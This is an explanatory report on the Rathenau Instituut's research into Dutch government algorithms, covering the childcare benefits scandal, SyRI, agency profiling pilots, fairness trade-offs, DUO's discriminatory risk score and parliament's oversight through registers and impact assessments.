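# The Rathenau Instituut on government algorithms, public values and oversight in the Netherlands

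## The institute, the childcare benefits scandal and the idea of public values

The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch public institute that studies how science and technology affect society and advises parliament on its findings. The government founded it in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment. Its present name dates from 1994 and honours Gerhart Rathenau, who chaired an advisory group on the social effects of microelectronics. The institute has written a good deal about the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use to pay benefits, collect fines and look for fraud. Most of that work followed the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the tax office pushed tens of thousands of parents into serious financial trouble.

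### What the institute may and may not do

Under its governing decree, the Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), the institute contributes to public debate and political judgement on questions that science and technology raise, including their ethical and legal sides. It serves both chambers of the Dutch parliament in particular, and the European Parliament. It may carry out or commission research. The decree does not give it the power to inspect public bodies, demand their files or impose penalties.

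The researchers therefore depend on agencies' cooperation. For *Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing Algorithms"), Hamer, Lemmens and Kool (2022) studied profiling at three executive agencies, the public bodies that apply the law to individual cases. They could include only agencies that agreed to take part. One agency's board declined an interview, and the researchers did not look inside any of the systems.

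The institute gets most of its money from the state. Its income in 2025 was €7.1 million, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), of which €6.0 million came from the education ministry through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. The academy employs the staff, about 60 people according to the institute's *Who we are* page, and must by decree protect the independence of their work. Outside clients, including ministries, paid another €1.1 million. Before accepting such a project, the institute checks, among other things, that it will be free to publish the results. The interior ministry commissioned *Algoritmes afwegen*, so the government paid for advice about itself. The researchers did not submit the full report to the agencies for approval.

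### The childcare benefits scandal

The benefits department of the tax office pays parents childcare benefit, an allowance towards the cost of daycare. The scandal involved a harsh law and its enforcement, a computer model that picked applications for checking, and a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These overlapped in time, and accounts of the scandal often conflate them, but investigators found different problems with each.

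For years the department investigated parents' applications and in many cases cancelled the allowance over small errors, so parents had to pay back what they had received. Many got too little information about the reasons, or none. A parliamentary committee heard witnesses under oath and presented its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), on 17 December 2020 (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). Five days later the junior ministers responsible told parliament that many parents had never stood a chance and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law (Staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2020). The committee blamed the lawmaker as well as the tax office. In *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Van Dam* (2021), the members of parliament Omtzigt and Van Dam read the finding as covering the courts too.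 They feared similar problems elsewhere in government and asked for a state commission on the rule of law.

Those findings concern law and legal protection. The detailed evidence on nationality comes from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which later also became the country's algorithm supervisor. The AP began investigating after a tip in April 2017. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), it fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

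That decision centres on the department's risk-classification model, in use since 2013. A self-learning algorithm scored each month's applications on dozens of indicators, and officials checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The department did need nationality data to check eligibility, because parents qualify for the benefit only if they are Dutch or live in the Netherlands lawfully. But not being Dutch is a poor guide to whether someone meets this condition, since a Belgian registered with a Dutch municipality meets it too. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status would have been less intrusive, so the model failed the test of subsidiarity, which requires that no less intrusive way to the same goal exists. The AP also judged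 the indicator discriminatory because it put comparable applicants at a disadvantage without a reasonable and objective justification. The minister accepted both conclusions.

The model selected 100 applications a month, so the nationality indicator can have influenced at most about 3,100 selections in the 31 months for which its use is documented. A selection led to a manual check, not directly to a reclaim. If that rate held from 2013 onwards, the model cannot by itself have selected tens of thousands of families, and most of them must have come under investigation in another way. The financial ruin resulted from what the department did after a check.

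The fine also covered the search for organised fraud. Staff requested nationality in all 213 database queries they ran for this purpose between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019. In 2014, after fraud signals, they had searched for all Ghanaian and, separately, all Bulgarian benefit applicants within set periods. The results included 6,074 Ghanaians and 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit. The tax office argued that a shared nationality could point to an organised group. The AP found no support for this in the queries and judged the practice discriminatory, and the tax office conceded that it had gone too far. The department had also kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which have no bearing on entitlement. In May 2018 its system held 1.4 million people with dual nationality, though the tax office could not establish how many were Dutch applicants for childcare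 benefit. The AP called this storage unlawful, but its finding of discrimination covered only the model and the fraud searches.

The blacklist was a separate application, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"), used across the tax office. Staff recorded proven and suspected fraud in it, and consulted it when they judged tax returns and benefit applications or drew up risk models. Hamer and colleagues date its use from 2012 to 2020. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) established violations from 4 November 2013 to 27 February 2020, and imposed fines totalling €3.7 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). The list had no legal basis, contained wrong and outdated entries, and covered more than 270,000 people, hundreds of them minors. People could be added without a proper investigation, and the suspicion often stayed on file after an investigation had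 cleared them. The tax office then automatically refused their requests for a personal payment plan. It did not tell people about their entry, even when they asked to see their data.

Hamer and colleagues report that the accountancy firm PwC found dozens of cases in which staff had based a fraud entry on nationality or appearance. That is a small share of the 270,000 people listed, but the tax office did not always know why it had listed someone, so the true number may well be higher. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites further examples from the tax office's own research into its fraud selection, which extended beyond the blacklist. Instructions to staff used Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality as a criterion for further investigation, and officials treated gifts to mosques as a sign of fraud.

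The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) continues to supervise the tax office's selection methods. In August 2025, it sent the office a letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, urging it to plan a check of its automated selection tools. The office delivered a plan on 1 December, and the AP responded in February 2026 with its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*.

A court ruling ended the use of the Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a fraud-detection system that was not part of the childcare affair. From 2014 SyRI linked data from municipalities, the tax office and executive agencies, and reported people with a raised risk of benefit or tax fraud to the authorities that had asked for an analysis. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI breached article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the intrusion on citizens' rights was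 out of balance with the public interest. The ruling rested on privacy, whereas the AP's case against the benefits model also rested on discrimination.

### Rule-based and learning algorithms

A rule-based algorithm is a set of if-then instructions written entirely by people, often to turn legal rules into code. The Sociale Verzekeringsbank, the agency that pays state pensions and child benefit, uses such algorithms to determine who is entitled to child benefit. A learning algorithm derives patterns from data. The agency developed one called SWAN, which estimates the chance that a pensioner on the single person's rate lives with someone. The agency says that a human always decides whether there was fraud.

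Learning algorithms are harder to account for than rule-based ones, because developers can inspect and change the code and still learn little about how the system weighs its criteria. Yet the institute does not regard rule-based systems as safe. It gave its reasons in *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, a note it wrote for the Senate in 2021.

One reason is that programmers have to translate the law into code. They can copy exact amounts and formulas almost directly, such as those in the Dutch law on income that creditors may not seize. But when a law leaves room for judgement, for instance on which defects are serious enough to withdraw a permit, the programmer has to fill the gap and in effect makes policy that parliament never sees. Another reason is that officials who used to judge individual cases lose the room to do so, because the system's design fixes in advance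 which situations it covers and what follows from them. Errors can also spread between agencies. A wrong entry in the police's number-plate file can get the same driver stopped repeatedly, and the mistake may have started at another agency.

The institute uses the childcare benefits scandal in this argument as an example of legislation that left no room for tailoring. That description fits the reclaims, where officials ruined people by applying a rule to small mistakes without exception. This required no prediction or search for hidden patterns. The description does not fit the selection model, which was a learning algorithm. Describing the whole scandal as a matter of simple rules leaves out this model, in which the AP found discrimination. Hamer and colleagues attribute responsibility more widely, to the algorithms themselves and to the laws, expertise and working culture around them.

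### Public values, rights and duties

The institute uses the term "public values" for the things a society wants to protect when it uses technology, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity. Its 2017 report *Opwaarderen* ("Upgrading") dealt with how to safeguard them in a digital society. The Rathenau Instituut's *Digitalisering in dienst van de samenleving* (2022), a message to parliament written in May for a debate on the government's digital plans, names safety, justice and democracy as examples and notes that the government also counts sustainability and autonomy. In 2025, reporting on its study of online tracking, the institute mentioned a narrower set of values, namely privacy, autonomy and safety.

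Public values are less definite than human rights, legal duties and professional ethics. A human right gives a person a claim against the state that a court can uphold, as the court did in the SyRI case. A legal duty requires particular conduct. For example, European data protection law allows an organisation to collect only the personal data its purpose requires. Professional ethics concerns how the people who build and use a system should behave, whether or not a law compels them. Public values overlap with all three, but nobody can bring a court case on the basis of "autonomy" or "democracy" alone, and no code of conduct settles how much of one value to give up for another.

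The institute sees this looseness as the reason to have the concept. It argued in 2022 that legal frameworks and ethical codes often do not give the full answer, so public bodies have to learn to weigh values against each other and show how they did it, which lets parliament check the result. The looseness is also a drawback, because the examples change from one document to the next, and an official cannot use an unranked list to decide what to do when catching more fraud means collecting more data.

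Hamer and colleagues use a firmer scheme for the part that law covers. They sort the relevant human rights into four clusters, taken from a 2018 academic study and from the IAMA, the government's 2021 impact assessment for human rights and algorithms. They illustrate each cluster with a Dutch case.

| Cluster | What it asks of an executive agency | A case where it came under pressure |
|---|---|---|
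| Privacy | A clear purpose for every use of personal data, and no more data than that purpose requires | SyRI |
| Equality | No unjustified disadvantage for a protected group | FSV entries based on nationality or appearance |
| Freedom | Information that allows people to make their own choices, for example whether to contest a decision | Parents who heard little or nothing from the tax office |
| Procedure | Reasons for a decision, a hearing and a fair chance to challenge it | Aerius, a program for calculating nitrogen emissions; in 2017 the Council of State found decisions based on it opaque |

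Equality covers indirect discrimination as well as open distinctions. An agency that selects people by postcode can disproportionately disadvantage an ethnic group that is strongly represented in that area, even if ethnicity is not a selection criterion.

The right to equal treatment has exceptions, but the Rathenau Instituut concluded that what the law permits need not be socially or politically desirable. *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes*, its message to parliament for a debate in November 2022, gives the example of the Koninklijke Marechaussee, the force that guards the Dutch borders. The Marechaussee used ethnicity in partly automated checks of people's identity, nationality and residence status. A court allowed this, reasoning that ethnicity can be an objective indication of someone's presumed nationality and that checking nationality is part of the force's job. The Marechaussee nevertheless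 decided to drop ethnicity from its profiles and selection decisions, partly for the sake of public trust.

The example worked when the institute wrote. The court had found no breach of a human right and no legal duty forced the change, so trust, a consideration outside the law, must have been at least part of the reason for it. In February 2023, however, the Court of Appeal in The Hague overturned the judgment and held that selecting travellers partly on ethnicity was discrimination. The case is now a weaker illustration of conduct that is lawful but unwanted, but it supports the institute's practical advice more strongly, because an agency that had relied on the first judgment alone would have kept discriminating until the appeal court stopped it.

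## When is profiling citizens justified?

Hamer and colleagues define a profiling system as a learning system that predicts people's behaviour from their data, so that officials can select cases for help or investigation. Officials still make the decisions. Two tests help determine whether an agency should use such a system. Subsidiarity requires that no less intrusive means would achieve the same goal, a test the childcare benefits model failed. Proportionality requires that the benefit to society outweigh the harm and risk to people's rights. The researchers found that three agencies had worked for years to reduce the risks of profiling but had put less effort into examining whether they needed it.

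### Three agencies and their pilots

The study ran from July 2021 to March 2022. The researchers interviewed 13 people at the Sociale Verzekeringsbank (SVB), UWV (which pays unemployment benefit) and CJIB (which collects fines). In November 2021 they presented their provisional findings to outside experts at two consultations, which agency staff also attended.

The researchers chose three agencies that said they were already taking measures against the risks, so these agencies are probably more careful than average. The SVB's board and CJIB's data protection officer declined to be interviewed. The researchers did not inspect any systems, so their evidence is mostly what staff told them. They also did not examine the benefits scandal, as Hamer and colleagues told parliament in May 2022.

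UWV was developing three scans. One looked for people who had lost their job through their own doing, one for people who stayed abroad without permission while on unemployment benefit, and one for people who might need help with job applications. The SVB had SWAN, a system for finding pensioners who may be living with someone. CJIB's system predicted which people with an unpaid traffic fine would pay after a phone call, so that staff could agree on payment before a bailiff became involved.

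UWV claimed that its scans were 2.5 to 8 times as effective as random checks. CJIB claimed a gain of 30% over not using its instrument. The researchers could not compare or judge these figures. CJIB's gain may partly come from the phone calls themselves rather than the choice of whom to call. UWV's multiples also mean little without knowing what share of all claims are wrong. If that share is 1%, a scan eight times as effective as random checks still selects 92 correct claims for every 8 wrong ones.

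All three agencies wanted to use profiling more to help people, but most of the pilots served enforcement. The reason is partly financial. A system that catches wrong payments makes the agency itself more efficient, while one that helps people gives it extra work and may save money elsewhere in government. UWV does have a system for helping people. Its *Customisation scan* estimates a client's chance of being on welfare so that UWV can adapt its services, according to the Algorithm Register entry last changed in December 2025.

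When the researchers asked about human rights, staff mostly talked about ethics or particular duties under data protection law. They said less about general administrative law, which participants in the consultations considered the core of responsible government. An agency that builds its checks around ethics and privacy may overlook other rights. Privacy checks were the most developed, and data protection officers had stopped some proposed designs.

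Each agency tested for bias in its own way, with its own outside advisers, and the test reports were not public. In the SWAN pilot, the algorithm selected mainly men. When colleagues raised this, enforcement staff tended to trust their own experience and did not always allow for unconscious bias. UWV staff thought it fair to use behaviour that people can influence, such as repeated calls to customer service, but not traits they cannot help, such as dark hair. This distinction is hard to maintain because someone who reads Dutch poorly may call more often, and the number of calls then becomes a proxy, meaning that it correlates with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it.

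### The zero option

All three agencies considered their systems proportionate. The experts were divided, and several wanted agencies to keep considering the zero option (*nuloptie*), the choice to use no algorithm. Hamer and colleagues recommended this too. They had found that agencies did not always count the cost of safeguards, such as data scientists, ethics advisers and committees. It was also unclear whether agencies always compared profiling with an alternative that carried little or no risk to rights. A scan that finds more fraud per check than random selection may lose its advantage once the agency counts the full cost of running it responsibly.

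The agencies replied that they had little choice, because politicians and the public want effective fraud control and smooth service, and budgets are limited. UWV's history supports them. After media reports of unemployment benefit fraud in 2018, the social affairs ministry told UWV to enforce the rules more strictly, partly by developing risk scans, according to a minister's answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament. An agency with such an instruction cannot easily choose the zero option unless the minister and parliament are also willing to accept it.

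### Seven recommendations and the cabinet's reply

The interior ministry replied on 7 October 2022 in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The junior minister, A.C. van Huffelen, agreed with all seven recommendations and promised to act on them.

| Aim | What the institute advised | What the cabinet promised |
|---|---|---|
| Workable rules | Have each agency record which post is responsible for which human rights question | Merge the existing guidelines into one implementation framework; ask about 20 public bodies to try the IAMA |
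| Ethical expertise | Train staff, appoint an ethics adviser, set up a citizens' panel | Training, and a desk for advice on responsible data use |
| Privacy | Give data protection officers a position from which they can intervene | A study of how well government follows privacy law; more money for the AP |
| Bias testing | Show how testing works; set up a national knowledge platform | Expert meetings where agencies share knowledge |
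| Information | Speed up the algorithm register | A compulsory register, at least for high-risk algorithms |
| Procedural rights | Review the complaints procedure for each new system; clarify what agencies must explain; consider limits on unsupervised learning | A place for objections and explanation in the framework |
| No tunnel vision | Keep the zero option open; measure effectiveness in a comparable way; explore profiling that helps people | A place for proportionality in the framework; a digital assistant that points people to benefits |

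In unsupervised learning (sixth row), an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The agencies had decided against it because they could not explain the results, even though early experiments suggested it might work better.

The cabinet was most concrete about guidelines, training and the register, and vaguest about the most far-reaching advice. Van Huffelen wrote that government should use algorithms only when it really needs them, but the letter does not mention the zero option, a common measure of effectiveness or limits on unsupervised learning. Without comparable figures, nobody can tell whether a system is worth its risks. The Rathenau Instituut noted in November that the cabinet could still develop the last two recommendations further.

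### Can anyone guarantee a system that does not discriminate?

By then parliament was asking for more than careful weighing. In a motion, MP Koekkoek had called on the government to stop any system that it could not guarantee was free of discrimination. In its November message, the institute argued on legal, statistical and technical grounds that agencies cannot give this guarantee for learning systems.

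Legally, not every distinction is discrimination. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, and may require a language that fewer foreigners speak if the job calls for it. People can therefore disagree about which distinctions are justified. This makes the demand for zero discrimination less clear than it sounds, but an agency could still meet it by making only justified distinctions. Courts and regulators settle some of these disagreements, as the AP did for the nationality indicator in the benefits model.

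The statistical part concerns fairness measures, which compare how a system treats different groups. One measure checks whether a group is overrepresented among the people selected, while others take differences between groups into account. A system can pass one measure and fail another. The institute concluded that choosing between them is a political decision because it depends on what one considers fair.

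An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Two groups of 1,000 people claim a benefit, and a system selects some of them for investigation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| People selected | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims among those selected | 100 | 50 |
| Precision (share of selections that are wrong claims) | 50% | 50% |
| Detection rate (share of wrong claims found) | 50% | 50% |
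| Correct claimants investigated | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

The system has the same precision and detection rate for both groups. Yet a person in group A who has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. Hamer and colleagues describe one test that checks whether the share of false positives, people wrongly marked as a risk, is equal across groups. The result here depends on the denominator. False positives make up the same share of the people selected in each group, but a different share of the claimants whose claims were correct.

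Better programming cannot remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of wrong claims in a group, then:

share of correct claimants investigated = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

If precision and detection rates are equal in both groups, the agency can investigate the same share of correct claimants in each only if the groups have the same share of wrong claims, or if the system finds no wrong claims or never selects a correct claimant. Suppose the agency lowered the share of correct claimants it investigates in group A to 5.6% and still found half of the wrong claims. It would then investigate about 44 correct claimants in that group, and precision there would rise to 69%, so the two groups would differ in precision instead.

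Although the measures conflict, some may still be better than others. The illustration assumes that the agency knows the true number of wrong claims, but in practice it knows only about those that earlier checks found. If officials checked group A more often in the past, the records will contain more wrong claims from group A, and a system trained on those records will repeat the pattern. A difference between groups on one measure is not automatically discrimination in law, because the agency may be able to justify it.

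The technical part of the argument is that a learning system might treat men and women differently without using sex as a criterion, because it has found a previously unknown link between credit card data and sex. Developers who detect such a proxy cannot always fix the problem, and the system may later start using another one, so the agency has to keep testing after launch. These tests may require data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics, which privacy law often forbids the agency to hold.

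The risk of new proxies is greatest in systems that keep learning while in use. An agency can keep a model unchanged after training, test that version and approve each update separately. This removes one source of new proxies but doesn't eliminate the risk, because a fixed criterion can still become a proxy when the population changes.

### The four options

The institute offered politicians four options, which they can combine:

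- **Decide what risk is acceptable.** Anyone who insists on a guarantee has to give up learning algorithms and could use random checks instead. These may catch less fraud or need more staff, but agencies often do not know how much better profiling works, and they forget what its safeguards cost.
- **Steer the use of algorithms.** Agencies could aim fraud systems at large violations, or use profiling to help people claim what they are entitled to. Politicians should discuss which fairness measure fits the purpose and review regularly whether the system delivers.
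- **Manage the risks better,** along the lines of the 2022 study.
- **Tighten law and supervision.** Lawmakers could allow agencies to use sensitive data for bias tests under safeguards, make it easier for citizens to prove discrimination, and turn guidelines into obligations.

Random checks are fairer in one respect, but if the agency in the illustration chose its 300 investigations at random, it would find 45 wrong claims instead of 150. It would also investigate 15% of correct claimants in both groups, more than the profiling system does in either. In the magazine for its 2023 annual report, UWV similarly argues that by concentrating on the 5% of clients with a raised risk, it does not have to bother the other 95%. This is a good argument for a system that predicts well. If the criteria barely predict who breaks the rules, some groups face more checks without any benefit to anyone.

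### UWV's scan for stays abroad

One of the scans in the 2022 study soon tested the agencies' judgement of proportionality. UWV completed the nationwide rollout of its scan for detecting stays abroad in May 2022, the month the institute presented its recommendations to parliament. The scan used cookies to link website visitors' IP addresses to their UWV client data to show whether they were abroad.

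UWV had checked the scan at length. In *Vragen Nieuwsuur Risicoscan Verblijf Buitenland*, its written answers to a television programme, UWV says its privacy lawyers were involved, its data protection officer gave a positive opinion and the accountancy firm KPMG validated the model. But UWV placed the cookies without asking for consent. The data protection officer had been warning about cookies since 2020, and nobody connected the warning with the scan until the rollout was complete. UWV asked for outside legal advice in September 2022 and switched the scan off on 7 February 2023. According to the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer, the lawyers found that UWV had collected the data unlawfully and that its structural use of internet addresses was disproportionate. UWV started the IAMA only in November 2022 and never finished it.

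The scan did perform better than random selection. UWV mixed the scan's signals with random cases, which made up 30% of the total, and did not tell investigators which were which. They judged the scan's signals worth further investigation four to five times as often as the random cases. This is better evidence than the figures in the 2022 study, because staff could not favour the scan. Still, only 460 of the 3,600 investigations that followed, about one in eight, led to a consequence such as a fine or a reclaim.

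It is hard to say whether the scan paid for itself. The 460 cases brought in about €2.5 million. UWV put the combined running costs of this scan and the one for culpable unemployment at €15.7 million a year, but could not split the amount between them. In its planning, it had expected €1.7 million a year in staff costs and savings of between €1.5 million and €5.2 million, so savings at the low end would not have covered the staff costs. When members of parliament asked whether the benefits outweighed the costs, the minister answered that enforcement also helps maintain public support for social security. That is a fair point, but it does not replace the comparison the institute had asked for.

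UWV at first left the closed cases alone but later decided to re-examine all 460, as the AP had advised, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023). The same letter describes an investigation into sickness benefit fraud in which UWV had searched for people living in Slovakia. An internal review found that this criterion breached the principle of equal treatment, and UWV stopped the project. The problem with the scan itself was privacy, so it does not test the institute's argument about discrimination.

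### DUO's checks on students

One test case is the student finance agency DUO, which pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. DUO used a risk score to decide whom to check. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that the score was higher for students who were younger, lived closer to their parents or were in vocational education. An outside firm could then visit the student's home, and DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine, according to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Senate.

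Students with a non-European migration background scored higher on these criteria, so DUO checked them more often. The AP found no objective justification and judged the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful, the IT magazine Computable reported. The education minister had already acknowledged indirect discrimination. The minister wrote to the Tweede Kamer that the ministry and DUO had designed the checks without proper evidence and maintained them poorly.

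People chose the rules in DUO's risk profile, which did not use a learning algorithm. They did so in a pilot with municipalities and fraud investigators before a 2012 law took effect, as another set of answers to the Tweede Kamer shows. DUO switched the profile off only in June 2023. Giving up learning algorithms is not enough to rule out discrimination, because fixed rules can contain proxies too. Random selection would have avoided this problem, though not prejudice in what officials do afterwards. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), members of parliament cited new research that found bias throughout the checking process.

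The case supports the institute's position on sensitive data. Researchers needed figures from the national statistics office to examine the effect on students with a migration background, and the office supplied them in 2024, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024). An agency that deletes all data on origin cannot run such a check by itself.

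The DUO case is also relevant to a question the institute raised at the end of its November message, whether the law should protect more characteristics, such as income. DUO gave vocational students higher scores than university students, although its own research found too weak a statistical link between type of education and misuse, according to answers in the Tweede Kamer (2024). Discrimination law applied because of the students' migration background. Type of education is not a protected ground under the Dutch equal treatment act, so the act does not protect someone whom an agency singles out only for attending a vocational school. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) counts vocational students among those harmed and calls for strict regulation of all algorithmic risk profiling.

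## What government must disclose, and what parliament can control

To assess an algorithm, people need to know that it exists and why its makers built it as they did. Parliament often lacks this knowledge. In its March 2021 note for the Senate, the Rathenau Instituut said this is partly because programmers make policy out of parliament's sight when they turn an open-ended law into code, even though they have no formal decision-making power.

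The institute wrote its note for a working group on AI that the Senate's justice committee had set up in September 2020. The Senate's core task is to check whether bills are lawful, workable and enforceable, so it has the most influence when it is reviewing a bill.

### Systems that need no new law

The police's Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem (CAS, "crime anticipation system") predicts where crime is likely. It never came before the Senate, because the existing act on police data covered it. By 2021 people were disputing its intrusion on privacy, its possible discriminatory effects and the value of its predictions. Such analyses concern streets or neighbourhoods, so they fall outside the definition of profiling in European data protection law. The cabinet acknowledged that they can carry some of the same risks as profiling, such as prejudice.

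Passing a law doesn't guarantee control either. SyRI was based on an act of parliament, and only a court ruling ended it. The Senate usually judges a bill before developers build the system, when little is known about how well it will work. In 2021 the institute saw few signs that SyRI had improved fraud detection or that predictive policing worked better than traditional methods. Such evidence tends to come from a pilot or daily use, and senators don't receive it unless they ask for it in advance.

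The institute proposed four points for senators to discuss with experts:

- how to anchor algorithms more firmly in law
- how to judge the proportionality of a bill
- how to secure human intervention and supervision
- how to stay involved after a law has passed

The first and third points can conflict. A more precise law leaves programmers less policy to make, but it can also prevent officials from helping someone whose situation nobody foresaw, as happened with the childcare benefit reclaims. The institute wanted programmers to have less freedom and officials to keep theirs. A law could do both by setting precise rules for ordinary cases and explicitly allowing officials to make exceptions. Scholars and the Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest general administrative court, had suggested giving software code a higher legal status, such as that of an official policy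 rule.

### The options and the government's answers

Experts discussed the four points with senators on 12 and 26 October 2021. *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming*, the Rathenau Instituut's closing note of September 2022, sets out their proposals. The institute helped choose the experts and commented on their papers, but it left the political choice to the Senate, so the proposals are not its own recommendations. Junior minister Van Huffelen responded to the proposals in a letter to the Senate on 16 February 2023.

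| Point | Option for the Senate | Van Huffelen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Make impact assessments compulsory and have agencies report them to the legislature | Agreed that a duty is desirable; still considering how to report the results |
| Law | Set legal requirements for explaining algorithms | Existing law already requires reasons; the government was collecting information about a possible extra duty |
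| Law | Ban certain AI decisions without human intervention | Rules already exist, and human intervention does not always add anything |
| Proportionality | Draw up a list of questions for bills and update it regularly | Could be a good aid |
| Proportionality | Work more closely with ministries and agencies, for instance through technical briefings | Agreed, and offered staff and knowledge |
| Proportionality | Set up a standing committee on digital affairs | A good idea |
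| Proportionality | Invest in more support for parliament | For the Senate to decide |
| Supervision | Ask for a "data budget", a yearly overview of government data flows | Preferred other measures, such as a chief data officer in each ministry |
| Later review | Require evaluations, and let some laws expire unless parliament renews them | Regular evaluation is desirable; an expiry date where possible |

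Van Huffelen agreed most readily to changes within the Senate. When proposals would bind the government, she mostly pointed to existing rules or measures already under way, except on impact assessments.

The institute noted that European legislation left national parliaments room to act, since no European proposal at the time included a data budget or a ban on certain automated government decisions. It also rejected the idea that technology moves too fast for lawmakers. Researchers had been working for years on the difficulty of explaining AI systems, for instance, and the problem had only become more urgent.

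Several options concern openness, but they serve different people. The public can use a register to see which algorithms government uses. A person can use an explanation to understand how an algorithm affected their own case, and parliament can use an impact assessment to see why an agency considered a system justified.

### The algorithm register

In 2022 the institute urged the government to speed up the register, which went online that December with 109 algorithms from 14 public bodies. An entry describes an algorithm and has several fields, including its legal basis, contact details and any impact assessments.

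Registering algorithms was still voluntary in 2024, according to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a discussion paper from the justice and interior ministries. The government was preparing a bill to make registration compulsory for certain algorithms. Ministries had agreed to register at least their high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025.

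The best evidence on the register's usefulness is ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the interior ministry. A researcher from the register's project team interviewed 50 people in May and June 2023, half a year after the launch. Of these, 27 welcomed the register and 28 thought it was not yet of much use to them as citizens. Twenty-eight found the texts hard to read, 24 worried about the small number of algorithms, and 18 worried about empty fields.

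Only 4 of the 43 conversations were with people interviewed as citizens; most of the others were with professionals such as supervisors and scientists. ICTU counted views that came up in open conversations, so the other 22 people did not necessarily find the register useful. The study is good evidence of what was wrong with the early version, but not of how many citizens would use a complete one.

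Journalists, interest groups and members of parliament can use the register to look for systems that may disadvantage a whole group, a pattern that nobody can see from a single case. They need complete entries to do this, but a voluntary register gives agencies little reason to supply them. Seven interviewees wondered why an organisation would publish a sensitive algorithm when it could mainly expect questions and trouble. In total, 27 interviewees thought the law should make registration compulsory.

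Another objection is that fraudsters could learn from the register. Van Huffelen named "gaming the system" as a possible reason for limiting openness, along with security and criminal investigations. The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep some thresholds and weights secret, but a much weaker one for hiding a system's existence, purpose or legal basis. The risk also differs between criteria. A student could not have changed their age to lower DUO's risk score, but could have registered at an address further from their parents. The institute noted in 2021 that openness need not mean publishing the full source code, although 13 of ICTU's interviewees wanted the full code published.

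In the closing note, the institute warned that some rule-based systems are so large that agencies struggle to explain a particular decision, and that records of the design choices are often missing. It advised linking any duty to explain with a duty to document. Documenting old systems could be expensive, but if an agency cannot reconstruct how its own system reaches decisions, leaving the system out of the register would hide that fact.

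### Explaining a finding and explaining a selection

Even a complete register would not show people why an official investigated them. The Rathenau Instituut's *Data-ethiek* (2023), an 8 February message to the Tweede Kamer, discusses this gap. An official who investigates possible fraud can give reasons for the outcome, but those reasons don't explain how the system works or why it selected the person investigated.

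UWV's scan for stays abroad is an example. The investigators did not know which cases the scan had selected, so they could explain what they had found, but someone else at UWV would have had to explain why the claimant was being investigated.

Dutch administrative law requires sound reasons for a decision. In its 2017 ruling on the nitrogen program Aerius, the Council of State held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such a program without waiting for a request. A year later it refined the rule, requiring authorities to provide the data entered for the particular case without being asked, and standard data on request.

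Those rulings concerned calculations used as the basis for a decision. The institute found it unclear which rules apply to algorithms that only help officials choose whom to investigate. European data protection law requires information about the logic of fully automated decisions, but in many government systems an official makes the final decision. Practice also varied between agencies. The SVB told the ministries that it used algorithms to establish people's entitlements, but that it did not explicitly mention them in its letters.

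France has a more specific duty. As the closing note describes it, a French public body must provide information about:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters it used and their weight in the person's own case
- the actions that followed from the processing

The closing note says that Belgium has similar duties, but the ministries' discussion paper mentions only a Belgian bill from 2021. The ministries called the French law interesting inspiration, but objected that where a legal rule leaves no discretion, a computer should reach the same result as an official, and telling people that a computer decided might worry them needlessly. This objection holds only if the code translates the law correctly, which people cannot check unless they know that code was used.

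A duty to attach an explanation to decisions would miss many of the people a system selects. Most of the investigations that followed UWV's scan had no consequence such as a fine or a reclaim, so the claimants may never have received a decision. The court in the SyRI case held that a risk report could have a considerable effect on someone's private life even if no decision followed. This is an argument for a separate notice about the selection, which an agency could send after the investigation to avoid warning a suspect.

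### Impact assessments for parliament

The IAMA helps an agency identify and reduce an algorithm's risks to human rights before using it. Data protection law already required an assessment for certain systems, but that assessment deals mainly with privacy. In 2022 the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion by members Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz asking for compulsory human rights assessments of algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them. The motion also asks the government to publish the assessments where possible.

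The motion asks for an assessment before use, and that timing matters as much as the duty to do one. UWV started the IAMA for its scan only after the rollout, so a rule that required an assessment at some point would have changed little.

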